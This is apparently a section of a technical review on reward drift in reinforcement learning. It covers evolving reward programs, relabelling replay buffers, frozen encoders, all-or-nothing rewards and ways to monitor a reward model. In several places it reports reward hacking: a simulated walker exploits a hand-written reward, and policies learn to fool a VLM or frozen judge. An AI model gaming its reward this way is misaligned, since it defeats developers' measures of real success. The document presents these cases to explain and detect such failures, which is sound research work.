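In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on writing and role-play, where no program can check the answer, and revised the reward every five training steps. With a fixed scorer, later answers received scores in a narrow range. This is a form of drift even without reward hacking, because the scores no longer distinguish good answers from better ones. GRPO then magnifies the remaining noise in the scores.

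The reward in EvoRS is a small program with three kinds of adjustable parts: the criteria, the way a judge turns each criterion into a score, and the rule for combining the scores. At each revision:

1. A language model called the designer examines recent answers and how they earned their scores, and looks for a fault.
2. It proposes several limited changes. For example, if answers contain invented statistics, it might subtract a penalty instead of adding one more criterion to an average.
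3. The program scores the same recent answers with the current reward and with each candidate.
4. A candidate replaces the current reward only if it corrects the faulty scores, preserves good ones and still separates answers to the same prompt.

Scoring the same answers twice separates the effect of the new reward from any change in the policy. The policies trained this way ranked first with all three judges and scored 2.1 points higher than the starting policy on writing and 4.8 points higher on role-play. Li and colleagues conclude from further tests that even a comprehensive fixed reward becomes unreliable on such tasks. However, one language model, Qwen3.5-27B, applied the criteria throughout. The designer can change the criteria, but that wouldn't correct a mistake the model makes under any wording. The final judges were also language models, so the results don't show whether people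 would prefer the answers.

### Stale scores in a replay buffer

Retraining also creates a problem for algorithms that learn from a *replay buffer*, which stores past steps with the reward each earned at the time. After the reward model changes, the buffer contains rewards from several versions of it. In the straight-line example, old visits to x = 1 have a reward of 0.54 and new ones have 0.04. If the buffer holds equal numbers of both, a network trained to predict the reward will predict about 0.29, which neither version would assign to x = 1.

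Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) solved this in *PEBBLE* by rescoring the whole buffer whenever they updated the reward model. On a simulated four-legged walker, this relabelling clearly improved average performance over ten runs. The complete method also let the agent explore before people or programs began to compare its behaviour. With 1,400 comparisons, the agent did as well on three walking and running tasks as one trained on the true reward.

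Lee and colleagues also gave an example of a problem that fresh feedback can correct. A simulated walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward earned the maximum score while using only one leg. A walker trained with their method on 200 human comparisons used both legs.

Relabelling is fast when the reward model is a small network but much slower when it is a VLM. Wu and colleagues measured 0.36 seconds per progress score. At that speed, rescoring a million stored frames one at a time would take 100 hours. The buffer must also store everything the reward model needs, such as the original images. Algorithms that discard each batch after use, as PPO and GRPO normally do, avoid relabelling but need more new rollouts. Christiano and colleagues chose such algorithms because their reward kept changing.

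### A frozen encoder under a learned bonus

A reward that depends on part of the policy can change without being retrained. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) adds a learned bonus to a language model's reward. A small network calculates the bonus from embeddings of the prompt and the answer. If the policy supplies these embeddings, every policy update also changes the network's input, even for identical text.

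Let h₀ be the embedding of a text at the start of training, h_t its embedding after t updates, and Φ the bonus. If Φ can change by at most L for each unit of distance between embeddings, then

|Φ(h_t) − Φ(h₀)| ≤ L · ‖h_t − h₀‖.

If L = 2 and the embedding has moved by 0.05, the bonus can change by up to 0.1. Chu instead takes the embeddings from a frozen copy of the starting model. The embedding of a given text then never moves, so the right-hand side is zero and the bonus does not change.

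Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the bonus was 0.002 with the frozen copy and 0.087 with the changing policy. The frozen copy also led to a higher win rate on a test of instruction following (90.8 per cent compared with 87.1). The frozen copy's variance should be exactly zero for identical texts, so the 0.002 presumably includes something else, such as changes in the answers. The bound guarantees only that the same answer keeps the same bonus, so the bonus may still be wrong for new answers that the policy learns to write.

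### Rewarding only the final outcome

Pu and colleagues argue for removing intermediate rewards altogether. They argue that partial credit trains the policy to pursue an imperfect proxy for success, and that rewarding only fully correct results removes that proxy. Their method, CANOPY, gives a reward of 1 if the agent's work passes every test for the task and 0 otherwise. Liu, Xu and colleagues offer some support from language-model reasoning, where reinforcement learning can work better with rewards for whole answers than with rewards for each step, which tend to be noisier and easier to exploit.

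The cost is the number of attempts, because GRPO needs groups that contain both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n contains both is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a task with a 5 per cent success rate, the chance of a mixed group, one with both successes and failures, is 34 per cent with 8 attempts and 81 per cent with 32. Pu and colleagues used 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks per update, or 259,200 attempts of up to 50 turns each over 90 updates. At a 1 per cent success rate, an 80 per cent chance of a mixed group would require about 160 attempts. If a robot needed a minute for each attempt, one group would take 2 hours and 40 minutes.

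With this amount of practice, average success on the standard test tasks rose from 32.4 to 83.2 per cent. Using groups of 8 instead of 32 lowered the result by 16.4 points, though those runs also had fewer total attempts. Giving partial credit for the share of tests passed lowered it by only 1.8 points, in a single run. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence for large groups than for all-or-nothing rewards.

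It also used real tests rather than a learned judge. A VLM's verdict on the final image is also an outcome reward, but the policy can still learn to produce final images that mislead the VLM. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) avoids this problem by training web agents without the additional reward model that Qi and colleagues needed, but this works only where developers can check success directly. For robots with a learned judge, outcome-only rewards may be worse than progress scores, which produced better policies in *RoboReward*.

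### Monitoring for drift

Developers can detect changes to the reward function by repeatedly scoring a fixed set of recorded rollouts. Before training, they choose perhaps 200 rollouts, including successes, ordinary failures and any known exploits, and have people label them. They save the exact images and text the reward model receives, along with its prompt, weights and version. They then rescore the same set at regular intervals and after every planned change.

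If the scores change, the reward function has changed. If a VLM's answers vary between runs, the developers first need to know how much variation is normal. Sun and colleagues found that rerunning a judge changed 6 to 9 per cent of its verdicts, or about 12 to 18 out of 200. A change in 40 of 200 verdicts would therefore suggest a new model or prompt. The labels help show whether the change made the reward better or worse.

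This check can't detect when the policy finds a new way to fool a frozen reward model, because the recorded rollouts don't contain examples of it. To catch this, developers need an independent measure of success on new rollouts. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes one for web agents. The agents practise on copies of websites, and a program queries each site's database to see whether the agent completed the task. For a robot, the measure could be a position sensor or a person who inspects the scene.

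People can inspect a sample of rollouts instead of every one. Suppose they check 100 rollouts that the reward model passed early in training and find 90 real successes, then check another 100 later and find only 70. The 20-percentage-point drop has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 rollouts each time, the standard error would be about 12 points, and the same drop could easily be due to chance.

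Developers who check only the rollouts that the detector passes can miss a decline in its accuracy while the policy is improving, because the share of real successes among those rollouts also depends on how often the policy succeeds. If the detector wrongly passes 10 per cent of failures and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of successes, that share rises from 50 to 90 per cent as the policy's success rate rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Developers who also inspect a random sample of rejected rollouts can estimate both error rates and compare them over time.

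Technical faults should be counted separately from the agent's own failures. Pu and colleagues excluded attempts that ended because a server had failed, since an all-or-nothing reward would have recorded them as failures by the agent. Without that distinction, a week of unreliable servers would look like a decline in the policy's performance.
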